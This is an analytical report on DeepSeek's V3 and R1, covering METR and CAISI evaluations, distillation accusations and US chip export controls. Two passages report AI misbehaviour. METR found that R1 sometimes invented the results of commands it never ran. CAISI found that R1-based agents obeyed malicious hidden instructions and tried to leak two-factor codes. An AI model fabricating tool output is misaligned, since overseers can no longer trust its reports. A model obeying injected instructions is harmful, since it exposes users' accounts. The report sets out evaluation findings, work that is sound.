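For METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the organisation used 83 tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Skilled people took between five minutes and eight hours over each. The model worked at a command line, could try things and correct them, and usually had five or more attempts at each task. METR then fitted a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is:

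*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

- *P* is the model's chance of completing a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.
- *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance is exactly one half.

R1's horizon was about 35 minutes. If *k* is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, R1 would complete a ten-minute task 78% of the time and a two-hour task 23% of the time. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

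V3's time horizon was about 30 minutes, or nearly 33 when METR recalculated it a month later on a slightly smaller set of tasks. That put it level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and behind the October version and o1. METR concluded that open-weight models, which had previously been much further behind, had reached the level of the best models of six months earlier. So the lag had shrunk before V3, which is some evidence of catching up in 2024.

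R1's time horizon was 35 minutes, barely above V3's 33. With *k* at 1, that difference adds about one percentage point to the chance of success on a two-hour task. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) calls the small gain striking, because the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview had been much larger on the same kind of task. DeepSeek had reproduced o1's gains in mathematics but not its gains in working independently. A likely reason, given in DeepSeek's own paper, is that the company had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking a software fix takes a long time, which slows training.

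METR also tested both models on six machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, and compared them with 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. V3, with eight hours per problem, did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile, and R1, with 16 hours, reached the 28th. R1 needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one hour.

METR placed R1 slightly above o1-preview and at about the frontier of September 2024, four months before R1's release, but the summary of the same evaluation gives a lag of seven months. METR may have counted from June 2024, when Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 was much weaker than the October 2024 version of Sonnet, which was three months old when R1 came out.

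These results bear on a dispute over Amodei's estimate and his claim that Sonnet was still well ahead of V3. A reply posted on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, objects that the Sonnet that excelled at coding was the far newer October revision. METR's results on its main set of tasks favour the objection, since V3 equalled the June Sonnet, which was about six months old when V3 was released, and trailed the October one, which was about two months old. But V3 did substantially worse than even the June version on RE-Bench, and Amodei also relied on internal tests that outsiders cannot see.

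METR may have underrated DeepSeek's models. V3's performance depended heavily on the software that turned it into an agent, and METR spent less time tuning that software for V3 than for other models. R1 could not call tools in the usual way, and it sometimes invented the results of commands it had never run. METR thought that basic further training on agent tasks might improve both models substantially. This is a reason to estimate a shorter lag in DeepSeek's research ability, but a customer who wanted an agent in January 2025 would have had to use the weaker version.

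### The American government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the government. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (the May update to R1) and V3.1 (released in August) with four American models. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other agencies, according to NIST's press summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

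The exact scores for eight of them reappear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December. These are percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | R1 (Jan) | R1-0528 (May) | V3.1 (Aug) | Claude Opus 4 (May) | GPT-5 (Aug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, exploiting known software flaws | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
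| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU, academic knowledge in many languages | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025, competition mathematics | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

V3.1 is the fair comparison with GPT-5, since DeepSeek released it two weeks later. The two models differed by less than a point on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5 led by 6 to 14 points on three science and mathematics tests, and by about 30 points in hacking. V3.1 beat Opus 4, which was three months old, on all three science and mathematics tests. NIST says the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in cybersecurity and software engineering, but this understates the gap in hacking, where GPT-5 solved 84% more Cybench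 tasks than V3.1.

DeepSeek improved quickly between January and August, more than doubling its scores on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which test the kind of work METR had found R1 weakest at. But CAISI did not run the American models of late 2024 and early 2025, so its scores cannot show how many months behind V3.1 was. It measured the gap on only one date, a result compatible with either fast following or catching up.

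CAISI also found that one American model did about as well as V3.1 for 35% less on average. DeepSeek had therefore lost the price advantage it held in January. In CAISI's security tests, agents based on R1-0528 followed malicious instructions hidden in their tasks 12 times as often as agents based on the American frontier models. R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of such tests, against 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A follower can close most of the gap in capability and still be well behind in safety, which capability scores don't measure.

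### What users preferred

R1 came closest to the leaders in a popularity contest. Chatbot Arena, a website that Berkeley researchers helped to build, shows a visitor answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A's rating is *d* points above model B's, then:

chance that a voter prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

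On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, a 20-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025, after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

The site gave models the same rank when the margins of error in their ratings overlapped. R1 had been out for four days, and a new model with few votes has a wide margin, which makes a shared first place easier to reach. Voters also mostly judge short exchanges, so the ranking provides little evidence of how well models do on long tasks, where METR and CAISI found DeepSeek weak. Still, the voters had no stake in the result and did not know which model they were judging.

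DeepSeek did better on tests that use another model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two answers, R1 won 87.6% of its comparisons and the October Sonnet won 52.0%. Human voters did not give R1 a lead that large, so the judge may have been responding to something other than quality.

### Whose tests to believe

A developer that picks its own public benchmarks tends to look closer to the leader than it is, even if it reports every score honestly. One reason is that strong models already score near the top of older tests. V3, Sonnet and GPT-4o all scored between 87% and 89% on MMLU, where a much better model could have gained only a few points. Public questions also leak into training text or guide what a developer trains on. The developer can also choose the tests, the rival models and the method of running them.

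Leakage of test questions into training data seems to have mattered less for V3 than sceptics feared. METR tested it on GPQA questions that o1 had reworded and on 18 that the test's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, and about 10% better on the unpublished ones. The unpublished set is small, but a model that had memorised the answers should have done worse.

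How the test was run mattered far more. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI measured 25.4%. On GPQA, DeepSeek reported 71.5% and CAISI measured 72.6%, so DeepSeek had not inflated all its scores. For SWE-bench, DeepSeek used a procedure with fixed steps for finding the fault and then writing a repair, while CAISI tested the model as an agent. R1 was bad at using tools, which the fixed steps did not require. CAISI noticed such differences on other models too and attributed them to agent software, token budgets, available tools and chance, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

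American companies' own figures were also higher than CAISI's. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced 74.9% for GPT-5, and CAISI measured 63.0%. DeepSeek announced 66.0% for V3.1, and CAISI measured 54.8%. CAISI's scores were 11 to 12 points lower for both models, so the gap between them was almost unchanged. Self-reporting therefore shortened R1's apparent lag on this test much more than V3.1's.

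CAISI also has a stake in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and its parent department runs the chip controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that the four American models did not include xAI's Grok, which had a record of generating misinformation and hateful language. Leaving it out may have made the American models look better in the comparisons of behaviour.

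The scores are more favourable to DeepSeek than Lutnick's words, and an agency trying to embarrass the company would be unlikely to have published a table in which V3.1 beats Opus 4 at mathematics and science. METR, which had no such mandate, had found the same weakness in long independent tasks six months earlier. Most of the eight tests in the table are public, as are DeepSeek's weights, so anyone with enough chips can rerun that part of the work. Outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks, but questions that a developer has never seen are the best protection against leakage. NIST used two such sets when it tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026.

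## What DeepSeek took from the leaders

A follower can spend less than a leader because it has less searching to do. Suppose ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and testing each costs $2 million. A leader that tries them in random order tests 5.5 on average, for $11 million. A follower that knows which one worked pays $2 million. If hints narrow the field to three, the follower tests two on average and pays $4 million. Even a follower that knows only that one of the ten works has an advantage, because it has reason to keep going after six failures, when a leader might give up.

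A follower can get help in six ways: proof that a thing can be done, published research, open tools and weights, staff hired from the leader, the outputs of the leader's models, and stolen secrets. DeepSeek certainly benefited from proof of what was possible, published research and open software. The dispute is almost entirely about outputs from the leaders' models.

### Help that nobody disputes

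OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed rivals that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought would work. DeepSeek may already have been experimenting with the idea, in which case the announcement mostly gave the company a reason to put more resources into it. DeepSeek needed less encouragement to build V3, since GPT-4o had been on sale for months and anyone who used it could see its quality.

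Much of the research DeepSeek built on came from the leaders. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work in steps, in 2022. OpenAI researchers published PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, in 2017. In 2022, they described the sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that most developers still follow. *DeepSeek-R1* cites all of this work except the transformer paper, which was already well known.

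DeepSeek also used free software. It generated R1's training answers with vLLM, an open program for running language models that began at Berkeley, and used the algebra library SymPy to check mathematical solutions. It pre-trained V3 itself and used open weights from Alibaba and Meta only for the small models it distilled from R1.

### Staff and stolen secrets

People who change jobs take knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, which papers rarely report. Liang told Waves in July 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas, which suggests that DeepSeek gained little know-how by hiring people from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Liang had reasons to stress home-grown talent, and V3's team was larger than V2's.

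OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek concern text that their models produced, not theft of weights or source code. Stolen weights or code would be far more valuable, because a copied set of weights reproduces a model exactly.

### How training on a rival's outputs works

A developer that distills a rival's model writes a large number of questions, sends them to the rival's paid service, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. The rival's model is called the teacher and the developer's own model the student. The training is the same as for examples written by people. It reduces this quantity:

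loss = −(1 ÷ *n*) × [ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *qₙ*]

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer, and each *q* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote at that point. If the student gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 0.84. If training raises these to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32, and the student is more likely to write the teacher's answer.

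A developer needs less text than an outsider to distill its own model, because it can see every probability the teacher assigned. For the next word, the teacher may have given 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "but", while an outsider would see only the word the teacher produced.

DeepSeek distilled R1 with a modest amount of text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it used 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. V3's pre-training text was more than 3,000 times as long. At OpenAI's price of $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $259,000, close to the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1.

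OpenAI hid the useful part of o1's output, its reasoning. Rivals could buy only final answers and summaries, which leave out most of the steps, wrong turns and checks.

A developer can also use a rival's model to grade its own model's answers, with the grades serving as rewards in reinforcement learning, or to write new training problems. Neither method requires imitating the rival model's answers, so hiding its reasoning does not prevent them.

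### What outputs can and cannot transfer

DeepSeek's small models are the best available evidence of what a student model learns, because DeepSeek trained them only on R1's written answers, as an outsider would have had to. All three students here started from Alibaba's Qwen models. The scores are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating.

| Test | R1 (teacher) | 32 billion parameters | 7 billion | 1.5 billion |
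|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 28.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, recent contest problems | 65.9 | 57.2 | 37.6 | 16.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 2,029 | 1,691 | 1,189 | 954 |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% of R1's score on LiveCodeBench. Its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Skill at familiar kinds of mathematics transferred easily, while knowledge and harder programming depended much more on the size of the student model. Distillation therefore does not replace pre-training, since a follower needs a strong base model to benefit much from a rival's answers.

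The students in the table were all much smaller than R1, so the table exaggerates what a student of equal size would lose. R1's own training provides a fairer comparison, because its third stage produced a full-sized model that learned largely from the second-stage model's answers. The third-stage model scored 78.1% on AIME, against 74.0% for the second-stage model, and was also slightly better on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek had kept only the correct answers, so the student learned from answers that were better than the teacher's typical ones. A student can thus slightly outperform its teacher, but it's hard to see how a follower could pass the leader by a lot this way, or learn a skill that the teacher does not have.

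Outputs also reveal almost nothing about how a model was built. DeepSeek could not have learned by querying GPT-4o how to balance the load among 256 experts or how to overlap communication between GPUs with computation.

### AI-written text in the web data

DeepSeek acknowledges at least one way that V3's base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. By 2024 people had posted many ChatGPT answers online, and programs that collect web pages picked them up along with everything else. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pre-trained V3 only on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models. It says it did not add any such text on purpose.

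Training on another model's answers that happen to be on the web differs from collecting them deliberately, partly in intent and partly in usefulness. A developer that collects answers deliberately chooses the questions, can ask for millions of answers on exactly the skill it lacks, and can discard the bad ones. Answers on the web are scattered, and people often posted them because they were funny or wrong. Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. Many people took this as proof of copying, although a model could pick up the habit from either source.

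V3's web text could not have given R1 any of o1's answers, because DeepSeek stopped collecting it two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI's best model at that point was GPT-4o. R1-Zero scored more than eight times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, which it could not have done by imitating GPT-4o.

The web text may still have helped R1 indirectly, by giving reinforcement learning some right answers to start from. DeepSeek argues that V3's base model could produce plausible solutions because it was trained on a lot of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out. AI presumably wrote some of that text, but DeepSeek does not give a percentage and outsiders cannot work one out.

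### OpenAI's first accusation and DeepSeek's reply

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in late January 2025. It told journalists that it had some evidence but did not publish it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had reportedly noticed the previous autumn that people it thought might be linked to DeepSeek were drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. The accusation concerns R1, and perhaps V3 as well, since DeepSeek was probably preparing fine-tuning data for both models that autumn.

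During peer review of the R1 paper at Nature, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. They acknowledged that the base model's web data contained AI-written text. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said he could not be 100% sure, but thought DeepSeek probably did not need OpenAI's examples, because other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that its training recipe was good enough without them.

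DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples and only OpenAI, which is narrower than many reports suggest. R1's training also included about 178,000 general examples for tasks such as writing and translation, some of which came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. According to DeepSeek's V3 report, its own earlier model V2.5 wrote the answers for such tasks and people checked them. This explains where V3's answers came from, but leaves open whether V2.5 was itself trained on the output of other companies' models.

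### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to a Reuters report carried by The News International, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". OpenAI also said it had seen accounts associated with those employees trying to get around its access limits by routing requests through third parties. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The Taipei Times (2026) describes the memo as being about the training of R1's successors. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, also treats it as an account of the year after R1.

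Eleven days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Long tasks, use of tools, programming, vision |
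| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through the technical details of their requests. Some requests asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which is a way to get reasoning text when a model's own reasoning is hidden. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, concludes that DeepSeek was effectively using Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't name any DeepSeek model that benefited or give any dates, so we can't draw definite conclusions about V3 or R1 from its accusation.

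DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total. Some could have been ordinary testing, because DeepSeek openly compares its models with Claude and GPT-4o and makes up to 64 attempts at each question. At 64 attempts each, the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would take 12,672 exchanges. But testing would not explain requests to reconstruct reasoning or to reword questions about dissidents. And 150,000 exchanges could be very useful for grading answers. DeepSeek trained the model that scored R1's helpfulness on just 66,000 pairs of answers, which V3 had compared.

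Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers because it supports export controls. In the same post, it argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so is not evidence against the controls. The numbers give that claim very little support for DeepSeek and some for MiniMax, whose 13 million exchanges are sixteen times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1.

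The White House joined the accusations on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He was describing campaigns then under way, not the training of V3 or R1. Defense One (2026) quotes him conceding that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", which fits the results of DeepSeek's small distilled models. According to The Next Web, the memo announced no sanctions. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name.

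Kratsios's memo did not establish how much distillation matters to any one company. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions against the Chinese laboratories, but concedes that the public record "does not yet show how central it is" to any of them and that the debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April would order the government to find out. A later presidential memorandum, described in The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, tells defence officials to work with willing companies on protecting their models, but provides no new evidence about DeepSeek.

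A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai instead sees the campaign as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places Anthropic's accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic considers distillation legitimate when a company does it to its own models, but objects to fake accounts and broken terms of service.

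### Did DeepSeek only copy?

Yusuf Mahmood, a policy analyst, claimed in written testimony for a House hearing on 16 April 2026 that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited a paper in which, he said, DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. The R1 paper does mention external data, such as contest problems from public websites, but it names only DeepSeek's own models and human annotators as the writers of R1's reasoning examples.

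The claim that DeepSeek only copied needs four things to be true:

1. **DeepSeek collected outputs from OpenAI's models before January 2025.** This is plausible. OpenAI and Microsoft both suspected it, and DeepSeek has not, in its reply to the referees, denied having access. Neither accuser has published evidence.
2. **It trained V3 or R1 on them.** It did so by accident, through the web. DeepSeek denies having done it deliberately for R1's reasoning, and nobody outside can check, because the training data are private.
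3. **The outputs supplied what was impressive about the models.** This is mostly false. V3's efficiency came from its design, which outputs do not reveal. R1's reasoning came from a method that works when others run it, and OpenAI hid the text that would have been most worth copying.
4. **DeepSeek could not have done as well in the same time without them.** Nobody knows. The replications that Tunstall cites show that R1's recipe is sufficient, but the replicators also started from base models trained on recent web text, with AI-written answers in it.

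The claim fails because its third premise is weak. It could still be true that OpenAI's outputs made V3 somewhat better and R1 somewhat quicker to build. They would have helped V3 most in its fine-tuning for everyday requests, where a developer wants the model to imitate a polished assistant's answers.

### Did DeepSeek do it alone?

R1 equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and contest programming but trailed on long tasks, and DeepSeek was only partly independent in building it. The company worked from a published architecture, published reinforcement-learning research and a public demonstration that the approach would succeed. The training data for its base model also included text generated by OpenAI's models. Some of DeepSeek's admirers nevertheless concluded that a Chinese company had independently reached parity with the Americans.

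DeepSeek also made real advances of its own. It invented latent attention, published GRPO before o1 appeared, and showed with R1-Zero that the reasoning gains do not require worked human examples. Its work has helped others in turn. Sun told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 "one way or another".

This evidence doesn't show how DeepSeek would do as a leader. Leading requires choosing a direction before anyone has shown that it works, and V3 and R1 required less of that than o1 did. But a company that depends on others for direction may still follow very fast as long as somebody is ahead of it.

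### What secrecy would change

Leaders can withhold two things, their methods and their models. The effects on a follower are quite different:

| Form of help | Leaders stop publishing methods | Leaders also stop selling their best models |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Remains | Vanishes, unless they announce results |
| Published research | Old work remains, and so does other people's | Same |
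| Open tools and weights | Remain, because others publish them | Same |
| Hired staff | Remain, and are worth more | Same |
| Model outputs | Remain | Vanish for new models |
| Stolen secrets | Remain, and are worth more | Same |

OpenAI released o1 but kept its method and most of the model's reasoning secret. DeepSeek still released R1 within 130 days, and several other companies were close behind. The secrecy delayed competitors by a few months at most. It may have caused some delay, since others began reproducing R1 within days once DeepSeek had published its recipe. But the method was simple and, at that stage, cheap to search for. A leader might keep a secret longer if it were more complicated or took a $100 million run to test.

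Restricting who can buy a model has worked less well. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it says companies there bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and a new account replaced each one Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Better detection may make it harder to get around the restrictions. Companies could also share what they know about suspicious accounts, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such sharing.

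Methods would still spread if only the American leaders kept theirs secret. Developers that publish their weights, including DeepSeek, pass on what they have learned from any source to every other follower. For example, latent attention spread from DeepSeek to Moonshot, which used it in Kimi K2, without any American company being involved.

If a leader kept its best model in-house, followers would have no outputs to train on, and if it also kept the model secret, they would have no proof that such a model was possible. No leading company has done this for long, because sales pay for the next model. The nearest example is o3, which OpenAI announced four months before releasing it. During those months, rivals knew what was possible but had no outputs to train on. A follower that relies on a leader's outputs cannot start collecting them until the leader starts selling the model. It therefore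 trails the finished model by the months the leader spent testing it, plus the time it needs to collect the outputs, train on them and release its own model.

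## What the export controls did to DeepSeek

American companies could keep their methods and models from DeepSeek, and the American government could keep chips from it. A shortage of chips puts a developer under a compute constraint, a limit on how many experiments it can run, how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. The three compete for the same computing time:

chips × hours = experiments + training runs + service to users

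Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips, which supply 14.4 million GPU-hours in two months. A final run the size of V3's takes 2.8 million of those hours, and serving as many people as DeepSeek served in early 2025 takes another 2.6 million. The remaining 9 million are enough for experiments that use about three times as much compute as the final run, which is within the range Lambert considers normal. If the number of users triples, only 3.8 million hours remain for experiments. If the company instead makes the final run four times as large, only 0.6 million remain, and it must train the model with almost no testing of its ideas beforehand.

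### Why a ban works slowly

The US ban on H800 sales to China did not stop companies from using chips they already owned. DeepSeek trained V3 more than a year after the ban, and it was still serving users on H800s in March 2025.

DeepSeek could buy H800s because of a mistake in the first rule, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, which Nvidia had introduced in 2017, because designing a new chip to fit the limits would normally take years. But Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses that let the company switch off faulty parts, and Nvidia blew some of them on A100s to slow the links, while the H800 needed only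 minor redesign.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023, though some of those chips had little to do with AI.

The cost of a ban then grows with time. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates that better methods multiply the effective computing behind AI models by 3 a year and that larger amounts of computing multiply it by 4.6, or 13.8 together. Take a leader that improves at this rate and a follower that starts level with it, learns every new method at once, but can never buy another chip. After a year the follower's effective computing has tripled. The leader had tripled its own after *x* years, where

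13.8^*x* = 3, so *x* = ln 3 ÷ ln 13.8 = 0.42

The follower has therefore lost nothing on the day of the ban, but is 0.58 of a year, or seven months, behind after one year and 14 months behind after two. Amodei similarly wrote in January 2025 that he expected the difference in chip numbers between DeepSeek and the American companies to grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

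DeepSeek's best-documented chips are the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. DeepSeek named them in its report, and the GPU hours it gave are consistent with the computation the model required. CSIS also cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of V3's techniques are ideal for chips with slow links between them. This is good evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s, but it does not rule out better chips. The company also had a motive to hide any H100s, because selling them to Chinese firms was never legal.

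Nobody disputes that High-Flyer had the older A100 chips. The Financial Times reported that it had more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022, before the first ban. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many.

SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, made the disputed estimate that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 chips of the H100 generation. The H800s and H20s among them were legal when Nvidia sold them, so only the 10,000 H100s would show that DeepSeek had broken or evaded the rules. Some Chinese news reports said DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, while DeepSeek reported in its paper that it used H800s. Nobody has published a document or photograph that would settle the dispute.

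In a statement Amodei quotes, Nvidia called DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant". The statement is consistent with what DeepSeek published about V3 and R1, but Nvidia had sold the chips, and the statement does not cover everything DeepSeek owned.

The House of Representatives' select committee on China took the opposite view in a report that its leaders announced on 16 April 2025 (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). According to MLex's *House report says DeepSeek is national security threat* (2025), the committee said that DeepSeek had used thousands of Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had directed his company to design a chip that could get around the controls. Neither claim proves a breach of the controls. DeepSeek had itself announced that it used thousands of Nvidia chips, and it is lawful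 to design a chip to fit a legal limit.

The House Select Committee on China's more serious claim was that DeepSeek got chips through shell companies and third-party vendors. Nine days later, the committee stated this as fact in its newsletter, *The Select* (2025). But The National CIO Review's *U.S. House Links DeepSeek to Chinese Military and Tech Misuse*, a summary of the report, says the committee was speculating about the route. The committee later obtained documents from Nvidia and said in a letter about them that Nvidia's support had allowed DeepSeek to improve R1 dramatically, but technical help with chips that DeepSeek owned legally is not smuggling.

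| Chips | Main evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, for V3 | DeepSeek's report, the arithmetic of the run, the model's design | Strong |
| About 10,000 A100s | Purchases before the ban, reported by several outlets | Strong |
| 10,000 H800s in all | SemiAnalysis | Good for several thousand, weak for the exact number |
| 30,000 H20s | SemiAnalysis | Weak, though the purchases would have been legal |
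| 10,000 H100s | SemiAnalysis and unnamed American officials, against Nvidia's denial | Weak |
| Blackwells, for V4 | Press reports, an unnamed official, traces in the published weights | Good for some access, weak for number and place |

Blackwell is the generation that Nvidia brought out after the H100's. It belongs to the period after R1, when the rules changed several times.

### The rules after January 2025

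| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence for sales of the H20 to China, which stops them |
| Summer 2025 | Washington lets H20 sales resume |
| 8 December 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will approve sales of the H200 |
| 31 May 2026 | The Commerce Department issues guidance on licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China |
| November 2026 | H20s and H200s are legal to sell, with a 25% charge on the H200, and Blackwells remain banned |

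Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the April 2025 requirement came in the same weeks as the House report. Nvidia faced a cost of up to $5.5 billion, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. The H20 is poor for training but good for running models, so losing it would mainly have hurt a company's ability to serve users and do reinforcement learning. Amodei had written in January that he thought Washington should ban the H20.

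The H200 is far more useful. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) calls it the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever approved for export to China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the looser rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Permission to sell the H200 did not guarantee that it would reach buyers in China. By February 2026 Beijing also seemed to have approved the chip, according to PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access*. But in November some 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. According to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, observers disagree on why, suggesting that China may be saving the purchase for a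 trade deal or that it suspects the chips contain surveillance technology. Beijing may therefore be partly responsible for a shortage in China in late 2026.

### Huawei's chips and the late arrival of V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, 16 months after V3, which had followed V2 by only seven months. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk in *DeepSeek V4*, attributed the delay to changes in how DeepSeek made decisions and to moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. Unnamed insiders told 36Kr that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, when it was adapting to different chips and its staff disagreed about the direction of training.

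This is the main account of the episode, and it relies on sources 36Kr did not name. They linked the failure to the change of chips but, in the passages ChinaTalk translated, did not say outright that the failed run used Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's editors thought the effort to show that Chinese chips could work had probably caused the failure. That is plausible, because DeepSeek had written much of V3's communication code by hand for Nvidia's hardware and would have had to replace it.

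DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for V4's training, ChinaTalk concluded, but prepared the finished model to run on Huawei's chips:

- It used a 4-bit number format that several makers' chips can handle, both to run the model and in the later stages of training.
- It wrote low-level code in TileLang, a language that software can translate for different chips, and relied less on Nvidia's own tools.
- It built a component that reduces the time experts spend waiting for data, and ran it successfully on Ascend chips.

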